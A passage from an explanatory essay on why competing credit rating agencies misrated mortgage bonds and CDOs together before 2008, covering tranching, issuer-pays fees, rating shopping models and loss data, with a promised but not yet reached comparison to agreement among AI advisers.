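# Why competing credit rating agencies failed together in 2008, and what this suggests for AI advisers

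## How mortgage securities were rated and who paid

Credit rating agencies publish opinions on whether borrowers will repay their debts. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, have long dominated the business. In the years before 2008, they competed to rate bonds backed by American home loans, and the banks that assembled and sold those bonds paid the agencies' fees. Investors who saw the same top grade from two or three agencies took the agreement as confirmation. Within a couple of years, the agencies had to withdraw a large share of those grades, and losses on the bonds helped set off a worldwide financial crisis. Economists still disagree about why the competing agencies failed together. Their explanations also matter outside finance. People can now ask several AI models the same question, and may take agreement among the answers as a sign that they are right, even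 though the models' developers compete for the same paying customers.

### What a rating claims

A rating is a letter grade for a debt. S&P and Fitch grades run from AAA through AA, A and BBB down to BB, B and below; Moody's uses Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on. Pluses, minuses and numbers divide most grades into finer steps, called notches. Bonds rated BBB- or higher count as "investment grade". AAA, the highest rating, means the agency judges default extremely unlikely.

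A rating is a claim about likelihood, so a single rating is hard to prove wrong. A AAA bond that defaults may have been the rare exception. Testing ratings requires counting how many defaulted among many bonds with the same grade. The agencies have also been careful about what they promise. S&P printed a disclaimer under its ratings telling users not to rely on them in making any investment decision, although many investors did.

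The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, reported in its *Proposed Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (June 2008) that S&P rated 197,700 issuers of asset-backed securities (the class that includes mortgage bonds), Moody's 110,000 and Fitch 75,278. No other registered agency reported more than 1,000.

### From home loans to tranches

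A residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS) is a bond repaid from a pool of home loans. To create one, a bank gathers a pool, usually of several thousand loans, and transfers it to a trust, a legal shell with no employees. The trust is meant to keep the loans out of reach of the bank's creditors if the bank fails. It buys the loans with money from selling bonds, then pays the bondholders from the borrowers' monthly payments. According to Moody's figures cited by the SEC, about $1.9 trillion of the roughly $2.5 trillion in American mortgages made in 2006 went into RMBS. About $520 billion of that $1.9 trillion was subprime, a loose term for loans to borrowers with damaged credit histories, stretched incomes or missing paperwork.

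The trust sells bonds in tranches, which take losses in a set order. Losses fall first on the lowest tranche until nothing is left of it, then on the next one up. Holders of the lower tranches receive higher interest in return. If every bondholder owned an equal share of the pool instead, every bond would be about as risky as the loans behind it.

A $100 million pool might be divided into three tranches. The bottom one is an unrated "equity" tranche of $5 million, the middle one is a "mezzanine" tranche of $15 million rated BBB, and the top one is a senior tranche of $80 million rated AAA. The table shows how three levels of loss would affect each tranche.

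| Loss on the pool | Equity ($5 million) | Mezzanine ($15 million) | Senior ($80 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% ($3 million) | loses $3 million (60%) | no loss | no loss |
| 10% ($10 million) | loses everything | loses $5 million (33%) | no loss |
| 25% ($25 million) | loses everything | loses everything | loses $5 million (6%) |

Dividing the pool into slices changes who bears the losses but doesn't improve the loans. The senior holders are safe as long as the pool loses less than the $20 million in junior slices beneath them. The rating agency supplied the forecast of how large that cushion needed to be.

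Actual deals had more tranches and often other protection against losses. The pool might be worth more than the bonds sold against it, or the borrowers might pay more interest each month than the bondholders were due, with the surplus available to cover losses. Sometimes an insurer guaranteed the senior tranche. But most of the protection came from the order in which the tranches took losses.

### Pooling the leftovers

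Middle tranches had fewer buyers than AAA ones, so banks turned much of this lower-rated debt into new AAA securities. They did this through collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities repaid from a pool of other debts. A CDO's trust buys around 200 existing bonds instead of home loans, then cuts the pool into tranches in the same way. CDOs became some of the largest buyers of subprime RMBS. In the CDOs that Fitch rated, the average share of subprime RMBS in the pool rose from 43.3% in 2003 to 71.3% in 2006. "Mezzanine" CDOs held mostly BBB tranches, but the agencies still rated most of a typical CDO AAA.

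The argument for doing so was diversification. Suppose a CDO buys the mezzanine tranches of twenty pools like the one above, $300 million of BBB bonds in all. It sells the top $225 million as AAA, leaving a cushion of $75 million, enough to absorb the loss of five bonds. If each bond has a 5% chance of becoming worthless and the failures are independent, the AAA tranche loses money only when six or more bonds fail, which would happen about once in 3,000 cases. If instead a common cause makes either all twenty fail or none, the AAA tranche loses money once in 20 cases.

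The table's middle row shows what happens if a nationwide fall in house prices costs each of the twenty pools 10%. Each mezzanine bond loses $5 million, so the CDO loses $100 million. That uses up the whole cushion and takes $25 million, or 11%, from the CDO's AAA tranche, while the AAA tranches of the original RMBS lose nothing. If every pool loses 25%, the CDO's AAA tranche is worth zero, while the RMBS senior tranches lose 6%. Two securities could therefore both be rated AAA but depend on very different conditions to avoid losses.

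The way the agencies rated CDOs made this harder to notice. They relied mainly on the existing rating of each bond in the pool and, in the SEC's phrase, did not "look through" the bonds to the home loans underneath. If an RMBS was rated too high, the error therefore carried over to every CDO that held it. Some CDOs held tranches of other CDOs, which added another layer. Others held only credit default swaps, contracts whose payments depend on how bonds owned by someone else perform. Banks could create these CDOs faster because they did not have to collect the bonds first.

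Many CDOs also had a manager who could trade the assets for several years after the sale. The agencies could not rate a fixed pool for these CDOs, so they rated the contract's limits on what the pool could hold. For example, if the contract required at least 10% of the pool to be AAA and let the rest be anything of investment grade, the agency ran its model on many permitted mixtures and gave most weight to the weakest. This method was somewhat cautious, but it still relied on credit ratings to judge how weak a mixture was.

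### How a deal got its rating

The process began when the bank, which the SEC calls the arranger in this role, sent the agency a file on the loans in the pool. For each loan, the file listed the amount, the location of the house, the borrower's credit score, and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The bank also sent its proposed tranches and the cushion under each of them. A lead analyst at the agency took charge of the deal.

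The analyst then ran a model that used between 40 and 60 characteristics of each loan to predict how many borrowers would default in economic scenarios of varying severity, and how much the trust would recover by selling the houses. To be rated AAA, a tranche had to withstand the harshest scenario. In the SEC's example, the model predicts that 40% of the loans default in that scenario and that the trust recovers half the principal on each. The pool then loses 40% × 50% = 20% of its value, so the AAA tranche needs a cushion of at least 20%. Milder scenarios determined the cushions for AA, A and lower grades.

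Next the analyst compared these requirements with the bank's plan. If the bank had proposed a cushion of 18%, for example, the senior tranche would be AA on the model's output alone. The analyst could accept that rating or decide that other factors justified a higher one, such as a loan servicer with a good record of collecting payments or the strong performance of similar pools. The procedure thus explicitly allowed for judgement, which mattered most when a tranche was close to the line between two ratings.

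If the analyst held to AA, the agency told the bank, which could accept the lower grade or change the deal to reach AAA. It could move 2% of the principal from the senior tranche into a lower one, or swap some of the loans in the pool. Banks generally wanted the senior tranche to be as large as the agency would allow, because AAA bonds paid the lowest interest and so were the cheapest way to fund the pool. This exchange was not improper in itself, but because the bank was aiming for the smallest cushion against losses that would earn AAA, any optimism in the agency's model meant thinner protection for investors.

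Next, a second model tested whether the monthly payments would arrive in time to pay each tranche, and analysts read the legal documents and reviewed the companies involved. The lead analyst then took a recommendation to a committee of staff who had not worked on the deal, and the committee voted. The agency usually gave the bank the result privately, and in most cases the bank could appeal before the agency published the rating.

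An agency typically earned its fee only if it issued the rating, though some contracts provided a smaller "breakup" fee if it did not. A bank that disliked a preliminary rating could therefore take the deal to a competitor before the public saw anything, and the first agency would lose most or all of its fee.

### From investor-pays to issuer-pays

For the industry's first sixty years, investors paid for ratings, an arrangement known as investor-pays. John Moody published the first publicly available bond ratings in 1909, and Poor's (1916), Standard (1922) and Fitch (1924) followed. White (2012), in *The Credit Rating Agencies*, dates the change to issuer-pays, in which the seller of a security pays and investors use the rating free, to the late 1960s and early 1970s. S&P announced fees for rating the bonds of towns and states in January 1968. When the *New York Times* asked an S&P vice president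 whether the fees might create a conflict of interest, he said they would not. Moody's switched in 1970.

White attributes the change in who paid to the photocopier, which let one subscriber cheaply copy a rating book for others, so fewer people had reason to subscribe. This is plausible but hard to test, and it cannot be the full explanation, since other publishers of financial information went on selling to readers. Another common explanation is that the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 frightened bond investors and gave sound borrowers a reason to pay for proof of their soundness, but this came too late to account for S&P's decision of 1968. Regulation may also have made ratings valuable to sellers. In 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying bonds below investment grade, and other regulators later imposed similar rules on insurers and pension funds, so a seller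 without a rating lost many of its buyers. These explanations are compatible, and none requires that anyone at the time wanted softer ratings, though the change may still have produced them.

In 1975 the SEC created a category called "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" and immediately placed Moody's, S&P and Fitch in it. Only ratings from recognized agencies counted for financial regulation, so other agencies had trouble winning clients. White describes the SEC as having become an opaque barrier to entry. It recognized only four more agencies in the next 25 years. Mergers absorbed them, and by the end of 2000 the original three were again the only recognized agencies.

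Congress saw this as a shortage of competition. In 2006 it passed a law to open up the industry, partly in the hope that more competitors would produce better ratings. By June 2008 there were nine recognized agencies, but investors in mortgage securities still typically looked only to the original three.

### Why investors wanted two ratings

Most buyers of mortgage securities were professionals at banks, insurers, pension funds and other institutions, but few could study the several thousand loans behind each bond, or the 200 bonds behind each CDO. They relied on ratings, and it became customary to ask for at least two. Many investment mandates, the written instructions to a fund manager on what to buy, required this.

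A second rating is meant to protect a buyer in the same way a second medical opinion protects a patient. Suppose an agency wrongly gives AAA to one bad deal in ten. If a second agency errs just as often but on unrelated cases, both will be wrong on only one bad deal in a hundred, so a buyer who requires AAA from both is a tenth as likely to be misled about a bad deal.

That gain assumes that the second opinion is formed separately. If the two agencies make their mistakes on the same deals, the chance that both are wrong stays at one in ten and the second rating adds nothing. The three agencies had their own analysts, models and committees, but they worked from loan data that the same bank supplied, and the SEC found their procedures "generally similar". One has to establish from the results how far their errors coincided.

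For a second rating to be useful, investors must also be able to see it when it is unfavorable. If three agencies make unrelated errors, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rating a bad deal AAA, a bank that consults all three and publishes any two AAA ratings has a 2.8% chance of getting them for a bad deal. The chance would be 1% if the bank had chosen two agencies in advance. The risk nearly triples even though no agency has lowered its standards, and the investor still sees two matching ratings. Rosa Abrantes-Metz, an economist who presented alongside White in 2012, observed that investors in this situation hear only the most generous opinion. They might guess that a missing agency took a harsher view, but they could not tell how much harsher. She asked her audience to imagine an agency that in 2006 had demanded a cushion large enough to survive a 40% fall in national house prices. Banks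 would have gone to its competitors, and its correct ratings would never have appeared on any bond.

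## How badly the ratings failed

*Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), by staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, measures the failure mainly by Moody's ratings. By 2007, these covered more than 90% of new RMBS. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of RMBS and $736 billion of CDOs. It gave its top grade, Aaa, to 42,625 of the 72,461 RMBS tranches and 2,160 of the 5,650 CDO tranches. Because senior tranches are much larger than junior ones, Aaa tranches made up 90% of RMBS and 84% of CDOs by dollar value.

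Moody's set a limit on the expected loss over five years for each grade. For Aaa, the limit was 0.0016%, or $16 on a $1 million bond. For Baa1, two notches above the bottom of investment grade, it was $6,050.

By June 2010, Moody's had downgraded $2.5 trillion of RMBS, equal to roughly half of what it had rated since 2000, and $564 billion of CDOs, equal to roughly three quarters. The cuts were also unusually deep. When a corporate bond's rating changed during the corporate bankruptcies of 2000 to 2002, it moved down 1.8 notches on average. Moody's downgrades of structured securities, which include RMBS and CDOs, averaged 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008.

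### The downgrades of July 2007

Mortgage defaults began rising sharply in 2006. In January 2007, Moody's reported that loans behind securities issued in late 2005 and early 2006 were going into foreclosure much faster than earlier loans had at the same age. In March it tested a hypothetical scenario in which a tenth of the bonds in a CDO holding only subprime RMBS defaulted and the rest were downgraded four notches. Moody's would then have to downgrade every tranche of the CDO, and those initially rated below Aaa would all lose investment grade. In April it forecast that the 2006 subprime pools would generally lose between 6% and 8%, and said it did not expect many downgrades of bonds rated A or higher.

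The first mass downgrade came on July 10. In the morning, S&P announced that it might downgrade 612 subprime RMBS tranches. That afternoon, Moody's downgraded 399 tranches issued in 2006, and the next day it put 184 CDO tranches on watch. On July 12, S&P downgraded 498 of the 612 tranches. National house prices had by then fallen only about 4% from their peak, and by early 2009 they were down 31%.

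These first downgrades included few top-rated tranches. All but one of Moody's 399 tranches were originally rated Baa or below, and S&P's 498 included eight AAA tranches. Moody's 399 were worth $5.3 billion, or 1.3% of the first-mortgage RMBS issued in 2006. Larger rounds of downgrades followed. Moody's downgraded CDOs in October 2007, and on a single day in January 2008 S&P downgraded or put on negative watch more than 6,300 RMBS and 1,900 CDOs.

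Meanwhile, the agencies kept rating new deals. After July 10, Moody's rated another $119 billion of RMBS, 90% of it Aaa, and another $51 billion of CDOs, 88% of it Aaa. It had tightened some of its methods by then, but the last bonds did no better than those of 2006. By mid-2009, Moody's had downgraded virtually all the Aaa and Baa RMBS issued in the second half of 2007.

After a two-year investigation, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that the July downgrades were the immediate trigger of the crisis. It said the downgrades made the value of mortgage securities plummet and the markets for them collapse. Testing that claim requires comparing the dates of the downgrades with price movements.

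### Downgrades, prices and cash losses

People who say that the ratings failed may mean downgrades, falls in price or cash losses. A downgrade is a change in an agency's opinion and doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has lost money. A fall in price is a loss to anyone who has to sell. It reflects the missed payments that buyers expect, but also how nervous they are and how many have cash to spend. A cash loss is principal that the trust never repays, and it may take years to emerge.

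Suppose an agency downgrades a $100 AAA bond to BB in 2008, the price falls to $50, and the trust eventually repays $98. An investor who can wait for repayment loses $2, while one who has to sell at the bottom loses $50. Many holders in 2008 could not wait. Some had to sell bonds that dropped below investment grade. The insurer AIG had sold protection on CDOs under contracts that required it to hand over collateral after downgrades, and those demands were a direct cause of the government's rescue of AIG.

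The best record of prices is the ABX, a set of indices that the data firm Markit launched in January 2006. Each index tracked the cost of insuring 20 subprime RMBS against default, with separate versions for different ratings. An index started at 100 and fell as investors expected more defaults. On February 27, 2007, the newest BBB index was at 67. Moody's did not downgrade Baa tranches in large numbers until October, almost eight months later. The AAA indices first dropped significantly in early August 2007, but Moody's downgraded hardly any Aaa RMBS until mid-2008.

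These dates support only part of the Senate subcommittee's claim. AAA prices fell within a month of the July downgrades, and investors may well have concluded that agencies that had misjudged the BBB tranches couldn't be trusted on other grades either. But the market for BBB tranches had shown signs of trouble since February, so the downgrades partly confirmed existing bad news. In its final report, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission identified the collapse of the housing bubble as the spark for the crisis. The downgrades could still have determined when the panic began, even if the underlying losses were coming anyway.

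The gap between downgrades and cash losses is even wider, at least for RMBS. The table uses the Commission staff's figures for securities issued in 2006. A security counts as impaired if it fell short by any amount on the principal it owed.

| Moody's original rating | Later downgraded | Impaired by 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| RMBS, Aaa | about 80% | just under 10% |
| RMBS, Baa | over 90% | over 80% |
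| CDO, Aaa | over 90% | about 80% |
| CDO, Baa | over 90% | over 90% |

In three of the four rows, most of the securities that Moody's downgraded also failed to pay in full. The exception is Aaa RMBS, by far the largest category in dollars.

### The case that AAA mortgage bonds held up

Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig (2018) based their dissent on that exception. For *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, they assembled data, largely from Bloomberg, on all American RMBS issued up to 2008 without the backing of the government-sponsored mortgage agencies. They followed the payments on each security through the end of 2013 and compared the accumulated losses with the original ratings. This method measures only the money that investors who kept their securities did not get back, regardless of downgrades or market prices.

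AAA tranches lost 2.3% on average. Subprime AAA tranches did particularly well, even though subprime loans defaulted first and most. A small share of the securities accounted for most of the market's losses. Ospina and Uhlig judged that the agencies had overrated the AAA tranches only modestly, and argued that their findings challenge the usual view that improper RMBS ratings were a major factor in the crisis.

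Subprime AAA tranches had a good record partly because the agencies knew that subprime loans were risky and demanded more protection for them. On average, a AAA tranche of a subprime deal had a 23% cushion beneath it to absorb losses, compared with 6% in deals backed by loans to borrowers with better credit.

The dissenting case is therefore strong. Investors who bought bonds in the largest group of AAA securities and could hold them got nearly all of their principal back, even though national house prices fell by almost a third. Reading "80% downgraded" as "80% lost" would greatly overstate the losses on these bonds.

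It's harder to conclude from this that the ratings were accurate, because the losses, though small for an investor, were large for a AAA rating. A loss of 2.3% is $23,000 on a $1 million bond, against Moody's benchmark of $16. On Moody's scale, an expected loss of that size would put a bond at Ba1, just below investment grade. The comparison is rough, since the benchmark covers five years and averages over good times and bad, while Ospina and Uhlig measured losses over a longer period that included a disaster. But a AAA tranche was supposed to withstand the agency's harshest scenario.

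Ospina and Uhlig's evidence on what the bonds repaid can't rule out that the ratings contributed to the crisis. Banks and insurers failed or needed rescue in 2008, when nobody could know what the bonds would have repaid by 2013. If ratings led those firms to hold too little capital against mortgage securities, or if sudden downgrades forced them to sell or post collateral, then the ratings could have contributed to the crisis even through bonds that eventually paid. The evidence does show that the panic was about much more than the money AAA RMBS would finally lose.

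### The losses on CDOs

The record for CDOs is far worse. *Collateral Damage* (2012), by Cordell, Huang and Williams of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, covers 727 publicly traded CDOs built mainly from mortgage and other asset-backed securities. Banks issued $641 billion of these CDOs between 1999 and 2007. The records came from Intex, the data and software supplier that the investment banks relied on.

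By March 2011, 213 of the CDOs had closed. For these, the researchers subtracted the principal that investors had received from the amount originally issued and found a shortfall of 78%. For the other 514, they added up the payments so far, estimated what the remaining assets would fetch, and applied each CDO's rules on who gets paid first. They put total losses at $420 billion, or 65% of everything issued. About 71% of that loss had already happened and the rest was a forecast, so a fair amount of error in their valuations would not change the result much.

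AAA investors also had heavy losses. Many CDOs had two AAA tranches, one ranking above the other. The senior AAA tranches lost 55% on average and the junior ones 80%, and more than half of the junior ones lost everything. Every lower grade lost more than 90% on average. The deals issued in 2007 lost 84% of their value overall.

Loss cushions explain much of the contrast with RMBS. According to Cordell and colleagues, the consensus in early 2007 was that subprime pools would lose between 3% and 5%. A typical AAA subprime RMBS would lose nothing until pool losses reached five to eight times that level. But pool losses of about 8% were enough to wipe out the BBB tranches, and the mezzanine CDOs with them. Moody's April 2007 forecast of 6% to 8% was already close to that point.

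Banks also used the same weak bonds many times. Cordell and colleagues found that 5,496 BBB subprime tranches appeared 36,901 times in the 727 CDOs, either directly or through credit default swaps. In this way, $64 billion of bonds became $140 billion of CDO assets.

Many of the worst losses fell on firms that had arranged the CDOs or guaranteed them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission named Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS among the arrangers, and AIG, Ambac and MBIA among the guarantors. They had kept the supposedly safest tranches because they believed their own models. This makes it harder to argue that everyone involved knew the ratings were wrong and was only passing the risk on.

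*The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (Barnett-Hart, 2009) gives a larger figure for CDO losses, attributing $542 billion of write-downs at financial institutions to CDOs. That is how much firms had marked down their holdings by early 2009, whereas the $420 billion is principal that investors did not or would not get back.

Ospina and Uhlig's findings are compatible with those of Cordell and colleagues. In slides from 2012, Cordell and colleagues agreed that AAA tranches of private RMBS had "largely performed as advertised", and cited a Moody's estimate that only 4% of the AAA subprime tranches from 2005 to 2007 would be impaired. The remaining case against the agencies is strongest for CDOs and for the lower RMBS tranches on which so many CDOs depended. Ospina and Uhlig's average for AAA RMBS includes neither. The CDO losses are not evidence that AAA RMBS were worthless. The CDO market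 was about a ninth the size of the RMBS market, and much of its loss came from the BBB RMBS tranches that CDOs held.

### Errors in the same direction

Most of this evidence concerns Moody's and S&P. The Senate subcommittee studied only those two (Insurance Journal, 2011), so there is no comparable public record of Fitch's internal documents. Fitch also rated fewer of the bonds. In 2000, each of the three agencies rated between 50% and 70% of new RMBS. By 2007, Moody's and S&P each rated more than 90%, and Fitch rated about 40%. Fitch might have lost business because it was stricter, but its market share alone cannot show that.

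Cordell and colleagues tested this more directly for CDOs by comparing losses on 1,840 AAA tranches according to which agencies had rated them, after allowing for differences in the assets, structure and year of each deal. Moody's and S&P alone had rated 1,306 of the tranches, and Fitch had joined them in rating another 364. If Fitch had approved only the sounder deals, the tranches rated by all three should have lost less, but Cordell and colleagues found no significant difference. A few other groups did look better or worse, but each contained only around 20 tranches, too few to say much about any one agency.

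Fitch was no more cautious than Moody's or S&P about some of the firms that held these securities. On the eve of Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy in September 2008, Moody's rated it A2 and S&P gave it the equivalent grade, A. Fitch rated it one notch higher, at A+. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff pointed out in the agencies' defence that most of the large firms in trouble that year never defaulted, because governments or other banks stepped in. An agency that expected rescues could have been right about those firms, but Lehman's creditors were not rescued.

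One nationwide fall in house prices would expose old mistakes at the same moment, whoever had made them and for whatever reason, so it is not very surprising that the ratings all collapsed within a couple of years. The direction of the mistakes is more informative. If each agency had misjudged some deals at random, it would have been too harsh about as often as too generous, and the others would often have disagreed. Instead, the agencies were too generous about the same kinds of security, most of all CDOs. Any explanation of the failure, including one that accepts Ospina and Uhlig's view of AAA RMBS, has to account for why firms with separate analysts and strong commercial reasons to expose a rival's mistakes erred in the same direction at the same time.

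## The view that sellers picked the most favourable ratings

If sellers chose which ratings investors saw, those ratings could be consistently too generous even when every agency was honest. In rating shopping, a seller sounds out several agencies and publishes only the most favourable ratings. The agencies may be too harsh as often as they are too generous, but investors never see the harsh opinions.

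Before 2008, banks could easily pick the most favourable rating, since they learned an agency's view in private and usually owed it little or nothing if they went elsewhere. The practice continued after the crisis. Brooks (2014) reported that sellers of bonds backed by commercial mortgages would invite up to six agencies to look over a pool of loans before choosing among them.

### How much the choice adds

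Suppose each agency's ratings are right on average, but each rating contains a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one notch, so about two thirds of ratings fall within a notch of the correct grade. If a seller consults one agency and publishes whatever rating it gives, the published ratings are also right on average.

When a seller consults two agencies, the ratings differ by 1.13 notches on average. The midpoint between them is right on average, and the higher rating is half the gap above it, so publishing only the higher rating overstates the bond's quality by 0.56 notches on average. Publishing only the highest of three ratings overstates it by 0.85 notches on average.

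Buyers of mortgage securities usually wanted two ratings, so it is more realistic to assume that a seller consults three agencies and drops the lowest rating. On average, the middle rating is right and the highest is 0.85 notches too high, so the two ratings that investors see are too high by an average of 0.42 notches.

These figures are smaller when the agencies tend to make the same mistakes. Let r be the correlation between any two agencies' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Each error then has a part that all the agencies share, which accounts for a fraction r of the variance, and a part specific to that agency, which accounts for the rest. The shared part raises or lowers every agency's rating of a bond equally, so the seller can't exploit it by choosing among agencies. The agency-specific parts have a standard deviation of √(1−r) notches instead of one,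 so each figure is multiplied by √(1−r).

| What the seller publishes | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of two | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Best of three | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Best two of three (average) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

Moderate correlation leaves most of the bias in place. At r = 0.9, less than a third of it remains.

### Why complex securities make it worse

Sellers had been paying for ratings since around 1970, so shopping alone doesn't explain why the trouble came more than thirty years later. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, proposed that the securities had changed. Their model has one seller, two honest agencies and many investors who dislike risk. Each rating is a noisy estimate of what the asset will pay, but is correct on average.

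The seller can first buy a private "shadow" rating from one agency and, after seeing it, another from the second agency. The seller then publishes both ratings, one or neither, and pays a further fee for each one published. Finally, investors bid in an auction, which sets the highest price at which the whole supply sells.

Hiding a rating has a cost for the seller, because investors bid what they expect an asset to pay minus a discount for uncertainty, and each published rating shrinks that discount. Suppose investors expect a bond to pay $100 and subtract $12.50 for uncertainty, so they would bid $87.50 without any rating. They consider each rating as reliable as their own first estimate, so they weight them all equally. The first agency values the bond at $105. If the seller publishes only that rating, investors' estimate rises to $102.50, the discount halves to $6.25, and they bid $96.25.

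Suppose the second agency's estimate is $103. Publishing both estimates raises the price to $98.50, because the gain in certainty outweighs the slightly lower estimate. If the second estimate is $90, publishing both would lower the price to $94.17, so the seller publishes only the first. Ignoring fees, the seller in this example withholds any second estimate below $96.25.

Skreta and Veldkamp call an asset more complex if its ratings contain more noise. Two agencies rating a simple corporate bond will give nearly the same estimate, so the seller gains almost nothing by choosing between them. For a CDO, their estimates may be far apart. The seller then has more reason to hide the lower one, and the higher one is further from the truth. If the standard deviation in the notch example doubles to two notches, the higher of two ratings is too high by 1.13 notches on average, instead of 0.56.

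In Skreta and Veldkamp's numerical example, the bias rises with complexity and then collapses at the point where the seller no longer seeks a rating. If ratings are almost pure noise, investors ignore them and sellers stop paying for them.

In the model, sellers also have a reason to make their products harder to rate. A seller who had to publish every rating would prefer a simple asset, because investors pay less for an uncertain one. A seller who can hide ratings may prefer a complex asset, because its ratings vary more and so the best of them is higher. The model shows that this incentive can exist, but not that bankers acted on it. The mix of securities did become more complex, as the theory requires. Skreta and Veldkamp cite figures showing that annual sales of CDOs built from structured securities grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006.

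### Whether buyers could have corrected for it

An investor who knows that published ratings are half a notch too high can subtract half a notch. Skreta and Veldkamp assume that investors instead take every published rating at face value. They justify this by arguing that the historical record came mainly from simple bonds, on which the agencies agreed and shopping did little harm. If investors did not notice that securities had become more complex, even rational ones would have kept trusting ratings until enough complex securities had failed.

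This is a reasonable explanation for a few years' delay, but it assumes that investors overlooked a lot. CDOs were visibly new and complicated. In May 2005 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned that their risks were difficult even for sophisticated investors and that nobody should rely on the rating agencies alone.

Bond prices also cast some doubt on the assumption. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (2019) found that issuers of ordinary corporate bonds shopped for ratings. New bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies that tended to rate the issuing company generously, and companies often delayed a less favourable rating until after the sale. The pattern was strongest for complex bonds, as Skreta and Veldkamp's theory predicts. But investors demanded higher interest on bonds with flattering ratings, so they had at least partly allowed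 for the bias.

Buyers of mortgage securities seem to have been wary of a single rating but less so when several agencies agreed. *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2016) compared the interest that mortgage securities paid at issue with their later losses. Among tranches with a single rating, those that paid more interest went on to lose more, which suggests that buyers had sensed some of the risk the rating left out. Among tranches with several ratings, the initial interest did not predict losses.

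### The case for disclosing unpublished ratings

If hidden ratings cause the harm, the obvious remedy is to reveal them. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) works out when this would succeed. In its model, the agencies are also honest, but investors are fully rational and allow for the possibility that a seller is hiding ratings.

If investors know that a seller bought two ratings and published only one, they will assume the worst about the other, because a seller with a good rating would have shown it. A seller whose hidden rating is mediocre then does better to publish it than to let investors imagine something worse. Once the mediocre ratings are published, investors assume that any rating still hidden is even lower, until no seller gains by hiding one. Investors who reason this way need only a complete and reliable list of the agencies each seller hired,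 not a rule that forces sellers to publish the ratings themselves.

Without such a list, investors who see one favourable rating cannot tell whether the seller obtained only that one or also obtained a second and hid it. In one of Sangiorgi and Spatt's numerical examples, converted here into dollars, a project costs $100 and pays $200 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Forty percent of projects are good, and each agency judges a project correctly 90% of the time. A project with one favourable rating has an 86% chance of being good, so it is worth $171. If a second agency disagrees, the two ratings cancel out and the chance returns to 40%. The project is then worth $80, which is less than it costs, so nobody should start it.

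In the example, sellers with one favourable rating seek a second 68% of the time and hide it if it is unfavourable. Rational investors know how common this is but can't identify the sellers who do it, so by Sangiorgi and Spatt's formulas they pay $143 for any project with a lone favourable rating. That price is fair on average, but it is nearly $30 too low for sellers who stopped at one rating and far too high for projects with a hidden unfavourable rating, which are worth $80. These bad projects go ahead because their sellers can raise more than the $100 they cost. Hiding unfavourable ratings therefore doubles the chance that a project with a lone favourable rating fails, from 14% to 29%.

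The remedy works only if investors know about every enquiry and realise that a missing rating was probably unfavourable. The trusting investors in Skreta and Veldkamp's model ignore missing ratings, so a list of the agencies consulted would not help them. They would need to see the unfavourable ratings alongside the favourable ones.

An enquiry is also hard to define. Skreta and Veldkamp pointed out that the line between informal advice and a rating is easily blurred, and that a seller who makes a tiny change to a deal can claim that the earlier opinion applied to a different security. Investors cannot expect the agencies to disclose enquiries voluntarily, either. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, an agency can charge more if it keeps the enquiry private, because sellers will pay for the option to hide a bad result. In 2009 the SEC proposed that sellers disclose their preliminary ratings, but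 it did not adopt the rule.

Unfavourable opinions could also reach investors if agencies published ratings that nobody had commissioned. These unsolicited ratings tend to be lower than the ones companies pay for. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) showed that selection could produce this gap, which might otherwise look like punishment for not paying. In their model, companies commission all the favourable ratings, so the unsolicited ones are lower on average even though they aren't biased downward.

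### What happened to securities with one rating

If sellers were hiding bad ratings, securities with only one published rating should have done worse than the rest. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this in *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) on 30,499 structured-finance tranches. These were the assets inside 534 CDOs that the bond insurers MBIA and Ambac had guaranteed, all issued between 2005 and 2007. They counted how many of the three big agencies had rated each tranche at issue and checked whether its rating had fallen by January 2008.

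With year of issue and type of security held constant, tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded than those with three. Among tranches initially rated AAA, the gap was 13.8 points, though it was smaller and not statistically significant in an alternative comparison.

The result depends heavily on those adjustments. In the raw figures, agencies downgraded 12.8% of the tranches with one rating, 16.2% of those with two and 21.8% of those with three, the opposite of the pattern shopping would produce. The raw comparison favours tranches with one rating, because single ratings were most common on securities from 2004 and 2005 and much rarer on those from 2006, when the loans were worse. But shopping doesn't explain why, even after the adjustments, tranches with three ratings did somewhat worse than those with two, except among tranches originally rated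 AAA.

S&P had supplied about 70% of the single ratings, and one episode shows why sellers might have preferred it for certain deals. Its model for CDOs backed by corporate debt assumed that companies in different industries defaulted independently, which let sellers reach AAA with a thinner cushion against losses than other agencies wanted. When S&P revised its criteria in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals on watch, 14 of which had no rating from any other agency. Mark Adelson, an analyst at the investment bank Nomura, took this as a sign of shopping for ratings. S&P may have sincerely believed in its assumption, but sellers could still have chosen S&P because that assumption was the most lenient available.

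Benmelech and Dlugosz concluded that some shopping probably took place, but doubted that it caused the collapse. More than 80% of the tranches in their sample had two or three ratings, and only about 6% had one.

### Securities with several AAA ratings

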